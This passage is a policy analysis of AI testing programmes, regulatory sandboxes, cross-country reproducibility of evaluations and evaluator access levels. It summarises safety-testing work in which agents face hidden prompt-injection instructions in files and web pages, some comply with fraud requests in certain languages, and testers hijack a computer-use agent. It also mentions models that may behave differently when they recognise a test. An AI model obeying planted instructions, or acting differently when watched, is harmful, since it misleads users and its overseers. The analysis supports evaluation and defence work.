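The European Union has the clearest example of testbeds as a public service. Its Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which started work in 2023, let companies try AI products in realistic conditions before selling them. There are four, each a network of sites in several countries:

- agrifoodTEF, for farming and food
- TEF-Health, for healthcare
- AI-MATTERS, for manufacturing
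- Citcom.ai, for cities and communities

The EU and its member states committed more than €220 million over five years to the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, an average of about €55 million each. Any developer can apply to use them, but they are aimed particularly at small companies that can't afford a test farm or a mock hospital ward. The facilities are close to what the American plan called for from DOE and NSF, and they have far more funding than NSF's planning grants.

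The facilities test products for their makers. A company that gets a poor result can change the product, test it again or go elsewhere, and the result has no legal effect of its own. It may still help the company prepare to show that the product meets the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission has a separate power to evaluate general-purpose models.

### China's pilot bases and compulsory tests

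China has similar plans. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI Plus" guidelines on using AI throughout the economy, which call for national pilot-testing bases for AI applications. In Chinese industrial policy, pilot testing is the stage between a laboratory prototype and full production, so the bases are mainly meant to help industries adopt AI. Like the European facilities, they could also produce evidence of reliability.

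Since August 2023, China has also required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee set out how to do the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

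These thresholds measure average behaviour, so a service could give unacceptable answers to one question in ten and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but passing gives almost no information about a rare and dangerous capability, where a single success could matter. The company may also carry out the assessment itself, so it could choose easy questions. And the rules don't apply to models that a developer uses only internally, however capable they are.

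China also has a counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing research bodies and has no large central staff.

### Comparing the programmes

| Programme | What it measures | Who may use it | Who sees the results | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (running) | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | AISI, on models that developers share | The developer and some government bodies; the public sees part | The developer may fix the problem |
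| CAISI (running) | National-security risks, including those of foreign models | CAISI and experts from other agencies | The developer and the government; CAISI had stopped publishing by November 2026 | The developer may improve the model |
| TEST AI Act pilot (bill) | How to measure the AI that federal agencies use | NIST and DOE | Reviewers from government, business and universities; Congress receives a report | The bill specifies nothing |
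| Section 102 programme (bill) | Capabilities, limitations and security flaws | Companies that volunteer, laboratories and agencies | The company and NIST see confidential material; others may receive aggregates | The bill specifies nothing |
| EU testing facilities (running) | How products perform in four sectors | Developers, especially small companies | Mainly the customer | The customer decides |
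| China's security assessment (running) | Harmful or forbidden content | Companies must complete it before offering a public service | The company and the regulator | The company can't lawfully launch the service |

Of these six, only the Chinese assessment has a legal penalty for failure. Such a penalty can make a test less informative, because it gives developers more reason to hide weaknesses. The lack of one helps to explain why American companies give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards. If a bad result could block a release, the same companies might supply only what the law required and train their models to pass.

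Voluntary testing can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose six of ten models would pass a test and four would fail. If the developers of two failing models decline to take part, the testers will report that six out of eight passed, or 75%, when the true figure is 60%. Better testbeds can't correct this, because the missing models are never tested. A government could reduce the error by requiring every developer above a certain size to submit its models, while leaving the consequences of a bad result to a separate decision. Neither American bill would do this.

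## Regulatory sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes attract volunteer firms, usually by offering them a regulator's advice and sometimes by offering relief from a rule or a fine. During the supervised trial, the firm and the regulator both learn how the law applies to the product.

Sir Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, proposed regulatory sandboxes modelled on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published its plans in 2015 and opened the first sandbox in 2016. Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that new digital products fitted badly with existing financial rules, so the FCA let selected firms try theirs on a small scale while it advised them. A 2020 World Bank review counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions, and Ahern identified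 them in 19 of the EU's 27 member states as of 2024.

### From application to exit

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states, but firms do not have to use it. The main users will probably be makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for assessing job applicants or borrowers, which must meet requirements on accuracy, human oversight and security before they go on sale. The European Commission adopted common rules for these sandboxes in November 2026, and their preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), describes most of the process. Spain's sandbox opened earlier and already provides some examples.

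A firm can apply only if its system is not yet on the market or has changed enough to need a new assessment, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*. The authority chooses among applicants based on the legal or practical difficulty each one faces, what regulators could learn, the public benefit, and the system's novelty and maturity. Spain accepted 12 of 44 applications, including those for a credit-risk tool, a facial recognition system and software that transcribes emergency calls. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing, while authorities may charge larger ones the actual cost.

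The firm and the authority next agree on a plan that sets out the objectives, the safeguards and the help that the authority will give. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a December 2025 draft of the rules that also required timelines and methods. The plan matters for technical evidence because it can stop a firm from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. For the credit-risk tool, a good plan would specify the version under test, the set of past borrowers to test it on, and the largest acceptable difference in error rates between groups of people. If the plan only required the firm to "assess fairness", the firm could report whichever measure looked best.

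The supervised trial can take place in a simulation or, on a limited scale, with real users. Data protection authorities take part if the system uses personal data. If a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears and cannot be adequately reduced, the supervising authority can stop the trial and must tell the EU's AI Office if it does.

At the end, the authority gives the firm written proof of what it did and an exit report covering the activities, results and lessons. Receiving an exit report does not mean that the system performed well, since firms whose systems performed poorly can receive one too. Reports on poor performance may be more informative.

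### What a participant gains

Participants still have to obey the law. If a firm follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaching the AI Act, but the breach is still unlawful and the firm is still liable for any harm to other people. Ahern thinks this limited protection may deter some firms, as may having to show a regulator how far they are from complying.

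Testing an AI system in real-world conditions doesn't count as putting it on the market, so the duties that begin at that point don't yet apply. A firm can also run such tests outside a sandbox, under separate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends this option to high-risk AI in more kinds of regulated product. For other products, including cars and aircraft, each member state may decide whether to allow it. Within a sandbox, the real-world testing plan is now part of the sandbox plan, so the firm needs only one plan.

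The exit report is most useful in conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Firms carry out some assessments themselves, and independent organisations called notified bodies carry out others. Notified bodies and the authorities that police the market must take an exit report "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". But completing a sandbox does not earn a system a presumption of conformity, whereas following the EU's official technical standards does, once those standards exist. The standards may therefore be the better route for a large company with good lawyers, and Ahern expects sandboxes to appeal more to small firms.

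Some scholars also want the exit report to carry a presumption of conformity, so that firms don't have to prove the same thing twice. This presumption would be reasonable for any requirement the sandbox tested thoroughly on the version the firm intends to sell. Applying it to the whole system would be a mistake, because a sandbox plan might cover only one disputed requirement.

### The missed date that the EU moved

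Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In mid-2025 only Spain had one open, while five other states were actively preparing theirs and four had announced that they would (Marcelin 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, citing Ahern). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't adopted the detailed rules, so states had to design their sandboxes and train staff without them.

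The EU then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The common rules followed on 10 November, which leaves states less than nine months to apply them.

The new date still leaves firms little time. The requirements for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, its firms will have four months to apply, agree on a plan, run a trial and act on the result. Spain took more than two months to get from the close of applications to the start of testing, and another eight to publish guidance based on the experience. Firms that build high-risk AI into regulated products have until August 2028, so a late sandbox could help them more.

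The same law allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to open its own sandbox. The sandbox would cover systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as the main products of the leading AI laboratories, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Small and medium-sized companies would have priority.

### Could firms choose the laxest sandbox?

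Marcelin warns that some national authorities will have more staff and money than others, and that firms may seek out less stringent sandboxes. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage". Governments have a motive to encourage it, since a reputation for easy supervision could attract AI companies.

A firm that did so could gain more lenient guidance, a less demanding plan and a more favourable exit report, but no sandbox can waive the AI Act. Lenient guidance has some legal value, because following it in good faith protects the firm from fines. A favourable report might help in a later conformity assessment anywhere in the EU, since the common rules are meant to have states recognise one another's results.

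The November rules are meant to prevent this by giving every sandbox the same criteria and templates, which an authority may adjust only where strictly necessary. That should make applications and reports look alike, but it can't ensure that two authorities examine a credit-risk tool equally thoroughly, or that both have someone who understands it. Mutual recognition could make the problem worse, because a lenient report would be useful in 27 countries instead of one.

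The worry that firms will shop around between sandboxes is still a prediction, since only one sandbox was running in the mid-2025 count. The exit report's weakness also limits what a firm can gain by shopping around, because a notified body can still find that the system fails. A presumption of conformity would remove much of that check, which is a good reason to settle the differences between sandboxes before strengthening what they can grant. Those differences could be tested by giving several authorities the same anonymised case and comparing their plans and reports.

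Outside the AI Act, European policy is becoming more flexible. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees this as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on common principles on 4 December. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that these principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and encourage cross-border sandboxes. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't change the AI Act's rules.

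### Singapore: testers instead of waivers

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is much closer to a technical test. It pairs organisations that use AI with specialist testing firms and waives no rules. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI, began with a pilot of 17 deployers and 16 testers in early 2025 and opened the permanent sandbox that July.

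The pilot focused on finished applications rather than the models inside them, and its organisers drew four lessons. Testers should start from the risks that matter in the particular setting, since a general benchmark may measure something the user doesn't care about. Suitable test data rarely exists, so somebody has to create realistic and deliberately difficult cases. Testers should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. Language models can help judge the results, but people have to check those judgments. The last lesson is supported by the earlier finding that GPT-4 judged plans poorly.

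Simple arithmetic supports the advice to look at intermediate steps. Suppose an assistant finds the right document 90% of the time and, when it does, summarises it correctly 95% of the time. If it can't give a correct summary without the right document, about 86% of its answers will be correct. A tester who sees only the answers would learn that figure but not that the search causes most of the errors.

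A deployer gets measurements of its own application, which an EU exit report doesn't guarantee. But the participants volunteered, and each pair worked on a different application with different measures, so the pilot doesn't provide a failure rate for AI applications in general or a way to rank the participants.

### Britain: testing the tools that test medicines

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced a sandbox for AI in drug development on 9 June 2026. Its first phase will test up to five approaches that use AI to predict how a medicine will behave in the body, including how the body absorbs and processes it and whether it may cause harm. The agency intends to find out how reliable these approaches are and whether they can support decisions about the safety of new medicines (MHRA, 2026).

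Reliability is the main question for this sandbox, which is also at an early stage. In September the agency was still asking companies and researchers how they use AI for this purpose, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

The two parts of the MHRA's question need separate answers, because a tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine what decisions it can support. Suppose a tool flags 80% of harmful drug candidates and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 20 candidates in 100 are harmful, it will flag 16 harmful candidates and 8 safe ones, so a third of its warnings will be false. If only 5 in 100 are harmful, about 70% of its warnings will be false. In both cases it will miss a fifth of the harmful candidates. Such a tool might help a company decide which candidates to examine first, but nobody should use it alone to declare a medicine safe.

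The sandbox has an advantage over most tests of AI because researchers can compare a tool's predictions with the known effects of many existing medicines on people. They would have to use medicines that were not in the tool's training data, preferably including some that failed, since a collection of approved drugs would contain few dangerous ones.

### The Cruz bill: waivers from federal rules

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them, and the agencies responsible for the regulations would review the request. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

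Supporters of waivers can reasonably argue that some regulations assume a human operator and make little sense for an AI system. A waiver would let people see what happens without the rule, which a sandbox under the AI Act can't do. But this works as an experiment only if somebody measures the harm and has something to compare it with. If a rule prevents one accident in every 1,000 uses, a company would need about 3,000 uses without it to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the extra accidents. Companies that obtain waivers may also be more careful than other companies, so a good record among them wouldn't show that the rule is unnecessary for everyone.

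Ten years is a very long time for a trial. Few AI products stay in use that long without major changes, so a renewed waiver could cover a system very different from the one the agencies first reviewed. Each renewal should at least require new evidence about the current version.

### Whether participation gets mistaken for proof

Critics of financial sandboxes have warned of "risk-washing", in which a firm's participation misleads customers into thinking its product is safe. The same could happen with AI. Under the EU's rules, leaving a sandbox explicitly does not count as approval, but a buyer who sees "tested in the national AI sandbox" in an advertisement may not know that. Official language can add to the confusion. Ahern quotes a description of Luxembourg's planned sandbox as offering no certification but "an assurance of compliance", and few customers would understand the difference.

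Ahern cites research linking financial sandboxes with higher venture investment, which is some evidence that outsiders respond to sandboxes. The correlation doesn't show whether investors rightly concluded that participants faced less legal uncertainty or treated admission as a sign of quality.

Under Article 57(8) of the AI Act, an authority can publish an exit report only if the firm agrees. Firms will presumably agree more readily when the report is favourable, so the published reports are likely to be more favourable than the full set. Authorities could reduce this bias without naming the firms by publishing at least how many trials they stopped and why.

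Defenders reply that the main benefit of a sandbox is better regulation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that the AI Act lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of its sandboxes and requires authorities to report lessons, including any recommendations for changing the Act. Spain's authority has used its first 12 projects to produce compliance guidance for other firms.

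A regulator can learn a good deal about common problems from twelve projects. A problem that affects half of all systems is almost certain to appear in a random sample of 12. The chance is 72% for a problem that affects one system in ten, and only 11% for one in a hundred. Spain chose its projects for variety rather than at random, so these figures are only a rough guide. Even a single case can reveal that a requirement is ambiguous or impossible to measure, which is often what a regulator most needs to know before enforcing it.

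The argument for sandboxes is convincing when they show regulators something they couldn't have learned more cheaply. The World Bank has found that advice centres can help far more firms, and sooner. If a sandbox offers only meetings with lawyers, an advice centre could do much the same job. A sandbox offers more when regulators can watch a working system fail, because they can then ask whether the required documents would have revealed the failure. Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on how well sandboxes work, so the case for them still depends more on this reasoning than on measured results.

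The most useful thing a sandbox offers for assessing reliability is supervised use in real conditions, which provides evidence that simulations don't. An authority can also require a fixed version, a plan agreed in advance and a record of every trial. But the EU only encourages authorities to offer or arrange testing facilities, and a sandbox without them may produce no measurements. By the weakest-link rule, good governance records can't make up for missing tests. A notified body that receives an exit report should therefore look for the version tested, the conditions, the number of trials and the failures, and give the report no weight as evidence of reliability if these are missing.

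## Whether the same test gives the same answer in another country

The EU wants a sandbox report from one member state to count in the others. A Portuguese assessor can sensibly rely on a Spanish report only if Portuguese testers would have found much the same thing.

A laboratory repeats a test by running it again with the same model, software, settings and scoring. A second laboratory reproduces the test by building its own setup and getting a similar result. Even then, the two may disagree about what the score means. If an agent fails to carry out a harmful request, one laboratory may attribute the failure to caution and the other to a lack of ability.

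Results are harder to reproduce when the system being tested is an agent, because an agent may take dozens of steps and a different choice early on can change everything after it. If two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each step, the chance that they still match after 50 steps is 61%. Testers can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, but some remains even at zero. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes this partly to the way providers process requests in batches. It also warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers.

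Tools add more variation, because a new version of a program may behave differently and a website may change between runs. The instructions to the agent also add variation, as do those to the judge, a second language model that many testers use to grade the results. The network's guidance does not yet cover agents. In February 2026, AISI reported agreement that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but no consensus on how.

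### The joint exercise on agents

The network has studied these problems by having its members run tests together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its largest exercise up to that point. AISI first published the results in July 2025. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on cybersecurity. The main aim was to improve testing methods. The paper identifies the models only by letters.

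An earlier exercise had tested models in conversation, with a single judge model, and its highest pass rates were about 99%. Even in its worst category, prompt injection, models did better than the agents did in any category of the new exercise. The models and topics differed, so this only suggests that agents are harder to keep safe. Based on lessons from the earlier exercise, the organisers also used two judge models and kept their verdicts off the human annotators' main worksheet.

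For the strand on fraud and leaks, each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In 38, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it followed the hidden instruction or refused the user's own request. The other 25 requests were harmless but vague or risky, such as emailing somebody whose name matched several contacts. In that case, the agent could pass by asking which contact the user meant.

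All the tools were synthetic, so they simulated actions without performing them. Some of the original benchmarks had used a language model to imitate the tools. The testers replaced it with handwritten code, because a language model might respond differently each time.

The two agents were Model A, a large model with private weights, and Model B, a smaller one with public weights. The judges were Model C, also large and private, and Model D, a smaller public model whose developer says it supports only English. Seah and colleagues define two measures:

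pass rate = tasks that people marked "pass" / all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the person and the judge disagreed / tasks that the person could mark "pass" or "fail"

Annotators could also mark a task "NA", for instance when a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have acted safely. An "NA" lowers the pass rate but does not affect the discrepancy rate.

| Language | Model A's pass rate | Model B's pass rate |
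|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Mandarin Chinese | about 39% | about 27% |
| Korean | 35% | 14% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

The Japanese, Mandarin and Korean rates come from applying the definition above to the institutes' more detailed scores. Model A did best in English, but Model B did better in French. Small differences mean little because each figure comes from one run of 156 tasks, so sampling error alone could move it by about eight percentage points.

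Some differences between languages were clearly about safety. Both agents refused in English to pose as a phone company's representative and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN, but complied in Telugu.

Other differences had more to do with ability. Canada's testers found that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, the agents will become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. Translation also caused failures, such as when some tools looked for an exact match to a name in Telugu script but the agent had converted it to the Latin alphabet.

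### When the judge is a model

Model C disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and Model D on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. France's testers pointed out that the judges didn't need to classify requests, because the testers already knew which were malicious. They wrote an alternative prompt that replaced this question with one about whether any of the agent's tool calls had failed.

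A judge can also be wrong about many individual tasks and still produce the right total. Japan's testers compared one judge's verdicts on Model A's English run with those of human annotators. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Kind of task | Passes according to people | Passes according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 46 of 93 | 61 of 93 |
| Hidden instruction | 25 of 38 | 10 of 38 |
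| Vague or risky request | 17 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| All tasks | 88 of 156 | 88 of 156 |

The judge was too lenient with harmful requests and much too strict about hidden instructions. These errors cancelled out, so a laboratory that checked only the overall pass rate would have found nothing wrong. If another laboratory used the same judge on a test set with a larger share of harmful requests, its overall pass rate would be too high. Testers should therefore compare the judge's grades with people's grades separately for each kind of task.

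### How two honest laboratories can report different pass rates

Model A had only one English run in the main exercise, but Canada's institute reported a pass rate of 57.1%, South Korea's 59.5% and France's 60%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but South Korea's other figures suggest a reason. One of them is that Model B passed 22.41% of the fraud tasks in Korean. No whole number of passes out of the 77 fraud tasks gives that percentage, but 13 out of 58 does, so South Korea's testers seem to have left out 19 tasks that they couldn't classify. They did the same for leaks and averaged the two rates to get 20.4%. By the exercise's own definition, the same verdicts give 22 passes out of 156, or 14.1%.

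People can also judge the same behaviour differently. Some annotators marked doubtful cases "NA" more readily than others. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people tended to fail it for partly complying, while some of the judge models passed it.

Suppose two laboratories study the same recordings of one agent doing 100 tasks. The agent acts safely in 50 and unsafely in 35. Ten runs end in a technical failure, and in the other five the agent starts something harmful but pauses to ask a question. The pass rate each laboratory reports depends on how it counts the last 15 runs.

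| How the laboratory counts | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failures and pauses are failures | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| It leaves out technical failures, and pauses are failures | 50 / 90 | 56% |
| It leaves out technical failures, and pauses are passes | 55 / 90 | 61% |

If a laboratory using the third method also uses a judge that passes a fifth of the unsafe runs, it will report 62 out of 90, or 69%. A laboratory using the first method, with human annotators, will report 50%. Both have reported honestly, and running more tasks wouldn't bring their results closer. But if both publish the four counts as well as the percentage, anyone can recalculate one laboratory's result using the other's method.

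### Changed settings and broken machines

In the cybersecurity strand, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. After checking that their setups gave consistent results, they changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks. A prompt asking it to reason in more detail lowered its Intercode score to 62%, but changing the prompt had no significant effect when all the tasks were analysed together. Removing a single tool also had no significant effect, because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing.

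Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting increased the number of different actions Model E tried on Intercode by about 142% and lowered its average score by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because two other settings limited the words it could choose from. The same temperature can therefore produce different amounts of randomness in different models. The paper's list of key findings attributes the drop in score to Model F, apparently by mistake, since the detailed results show it in Model E.

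Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped either model. But higher limits help newer models, so laboratories shouldn't settle on one permanent limit.

Chance affected results on individual tasks more than the average success rate. Over ten attempts, Model F had a mix of successes and failures on 57% of the Intercode puzzles, and Model E did on 49%. Uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

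The virtual machines also had faults. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the agent had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser, but the virtual machine couldn't find the website. Both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts.

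Seah and colleagues conclude that the faults may have lowered the measured success rates, although a keyword search can miss faults or report false ones, and some of the affected puzzles had other solutions. An automated scan also found internet problems in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode puzzles. A laboratory that closed its internet connection to contain the agents could therefore get a lower score for the same model than one that left it open. Before comparing scores, laboratories should confirm that every task can be solved in each of their environments.

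### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model well behind the leading American models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking as of June.

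ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most successful models did so six and seven times.

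The institutes call these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure capability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The assessment combines the two institutes' work into one set of results. It shows that two governments can agree on a method and a conclusion, but not that their laboratories would have got the same scores if they had tested the model separately. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and AISI intended to test the model again once they were published. Published weights would also let a Chinese laboratory rerun ExploitBench, a public benchmark. The laboratory would need access to The Last Ones, or a faithful copy, to check the other result.

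### Standards for testing AI

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance that same month. It advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the most each model can do. Two laboratories can therefore follow the guidance and still get different scores. The network also tells evaluators to keep full records of the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, software version and settings. A second laboratory can use those records to look for the cause of a difference.

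Formal standards are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published a specification that applies existing software-testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025), and another part on verification and validation was in draft in 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed part on benchmarks and red-teaming, meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

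ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, says in *AI Standards for Global Impact* that the glossaries of the main standards bodies overlap only partly, which makes it hard to compare results across borders. It also notes that models now change weekly, so an annual certificate soon goes out of date.

### How other industries accept foreign test results

In many industries, a buyer or regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's result without repeating the test, because a national accreditation body has checked the laboratory. The accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025, and returns for regular inspections. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, and those that pass can sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Global ACI, launched in January 2026, runs the worldwide arrangement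 (Global ACI, 2026).

Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* gives an example close to AI. France's accreditation body approved a laboratory that tests whether fakes can fool fingerprint and face recognition systems. Under an EU regulation, other member states now recognize the laboratory's assessments too. Recognition applies only to the kinds of test the accreditation covers. Each country can still set its own requirements, so a regulator can accept a measured error rate as accurate and still decide it is too high.

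Accreditation for AI has begun where the methods are most settled. The Dutch accreditation body has approved the testing company DEKRA to assess high-risk biometric systems (Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*). In Britain, UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, which is different from measuring what a model does. Singapore comes closer to accrediting such measurement with a programme, planned to open by the third quarter of 2026, for firms that look for weaknesses in AI products (EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). Accreditation would last 12 months, after which a firm would have to show that its skills were still up to date (AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*).

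None of this yet gives a government good reason to accept a foreign pass rate for an agent without checking how the laboratory got it. Accreditation can show that a laboratory follows its method competently, but two competent laboratories with different methods could still report pass rates of 50% and 69% for the same recordings.

Other industries look for such differences through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers. A common measure is

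z = (laboratory's result − agreed result) / accepted spread between laboratories.

A z-score above 2 or below -2 is a warning, and one above 3 or below -3 calls for correction. If the agreed pass rate is 50% and the accepted spread is 4 percentage points, a laboratory that reports 61% has a z-score of 2.75 (11 divided by 4), which is a warning.

For agents, every laboratory could receive the same recordings in one round, to check how it grades, and the same model and sandbox in another, to check how it runs a test. The model would need public weights or a version its provider had agreed not to change, since otherwise the laboratories might be testing different models under the same name.

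## Who gets to test, and who may publish

Proficiency testing can show that a laboratory runs and grades its tests competently. A competent laboratory may still miss a danger because the developer gave it too little access. It may also find a danger and keep quiet, because it depends on the developer or needs the developer's permission to publish.

Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely as not to have some dangerous capability. A tester with good access would find the capability 80% of the time if it exists, never raises a false alarm, and publishes whatever it finds. If this tester reports no danger, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to

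(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%.

If poor access halves the detection rate to 40%, the same report lowers the probability only to about 38%. The probability is also about 38% if the tester has good access but reports half of its bad findings as reassuring ones. With both problems it is 44%, so the reader has learned very little. The report could be worded identically in all these cases, so readers need to know the terms on which the tester worked.

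### Levels of access

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels that combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can find | When it might be enough |
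|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal information | Dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour that appear in the output; ways around the safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal readings, such as the probability of each possible next word; substantial information | Rare outputs and specific weaknesses, with fewer tries | A model with a significant jump in capabilities |
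| AL3, "white-box" | All internal readings and the ability to train the model further; comprehensive information | Abilities that prompts alone don't bring out; weaknesses visible only in the internal states | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

A tester can learn a good deal at AL1 if the developer supplies a version without refusals or filters. A tester who has only the public product can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are hiding it, and query limits may keep the sample too small. Testing the public product also means that people are already using the model before the tester can examine it.

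AL2 helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer reveals the probability of each successive word, the tester can multiply the probabilities of the words in that answer and get 1 in 10,000 directly. But this works only for the exact wording the tester thought of.

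At AL3, the tester can train the model on a few examples of a task. If the model's score then jumps, the earlier prompts had probably failed to bring out an ability it already had. The tester can also change the model's internal states, which is necessary for measuring how recognizing a test affects its behavior. The developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the weights for any of this, because testers can do much of the analysis through a controlled interface.

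Testers also need enough time, because a short assessment can miss serious flaws. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, CAISI's team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

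The levels are convenient labels, but one label can hide that a tester has plenty of one resource and little of another. A tester might have every internal reading but only three days to use them, or have many company documents but only be able to question the model. Reporting the model access, the information and the time separately is more informative.

### What access can give away

Greater access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. According to Charnock and colleagues, someone who sees enough word probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design. Knowledge of the safety filters would help an attacker get past them, and a dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who work for several companies may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

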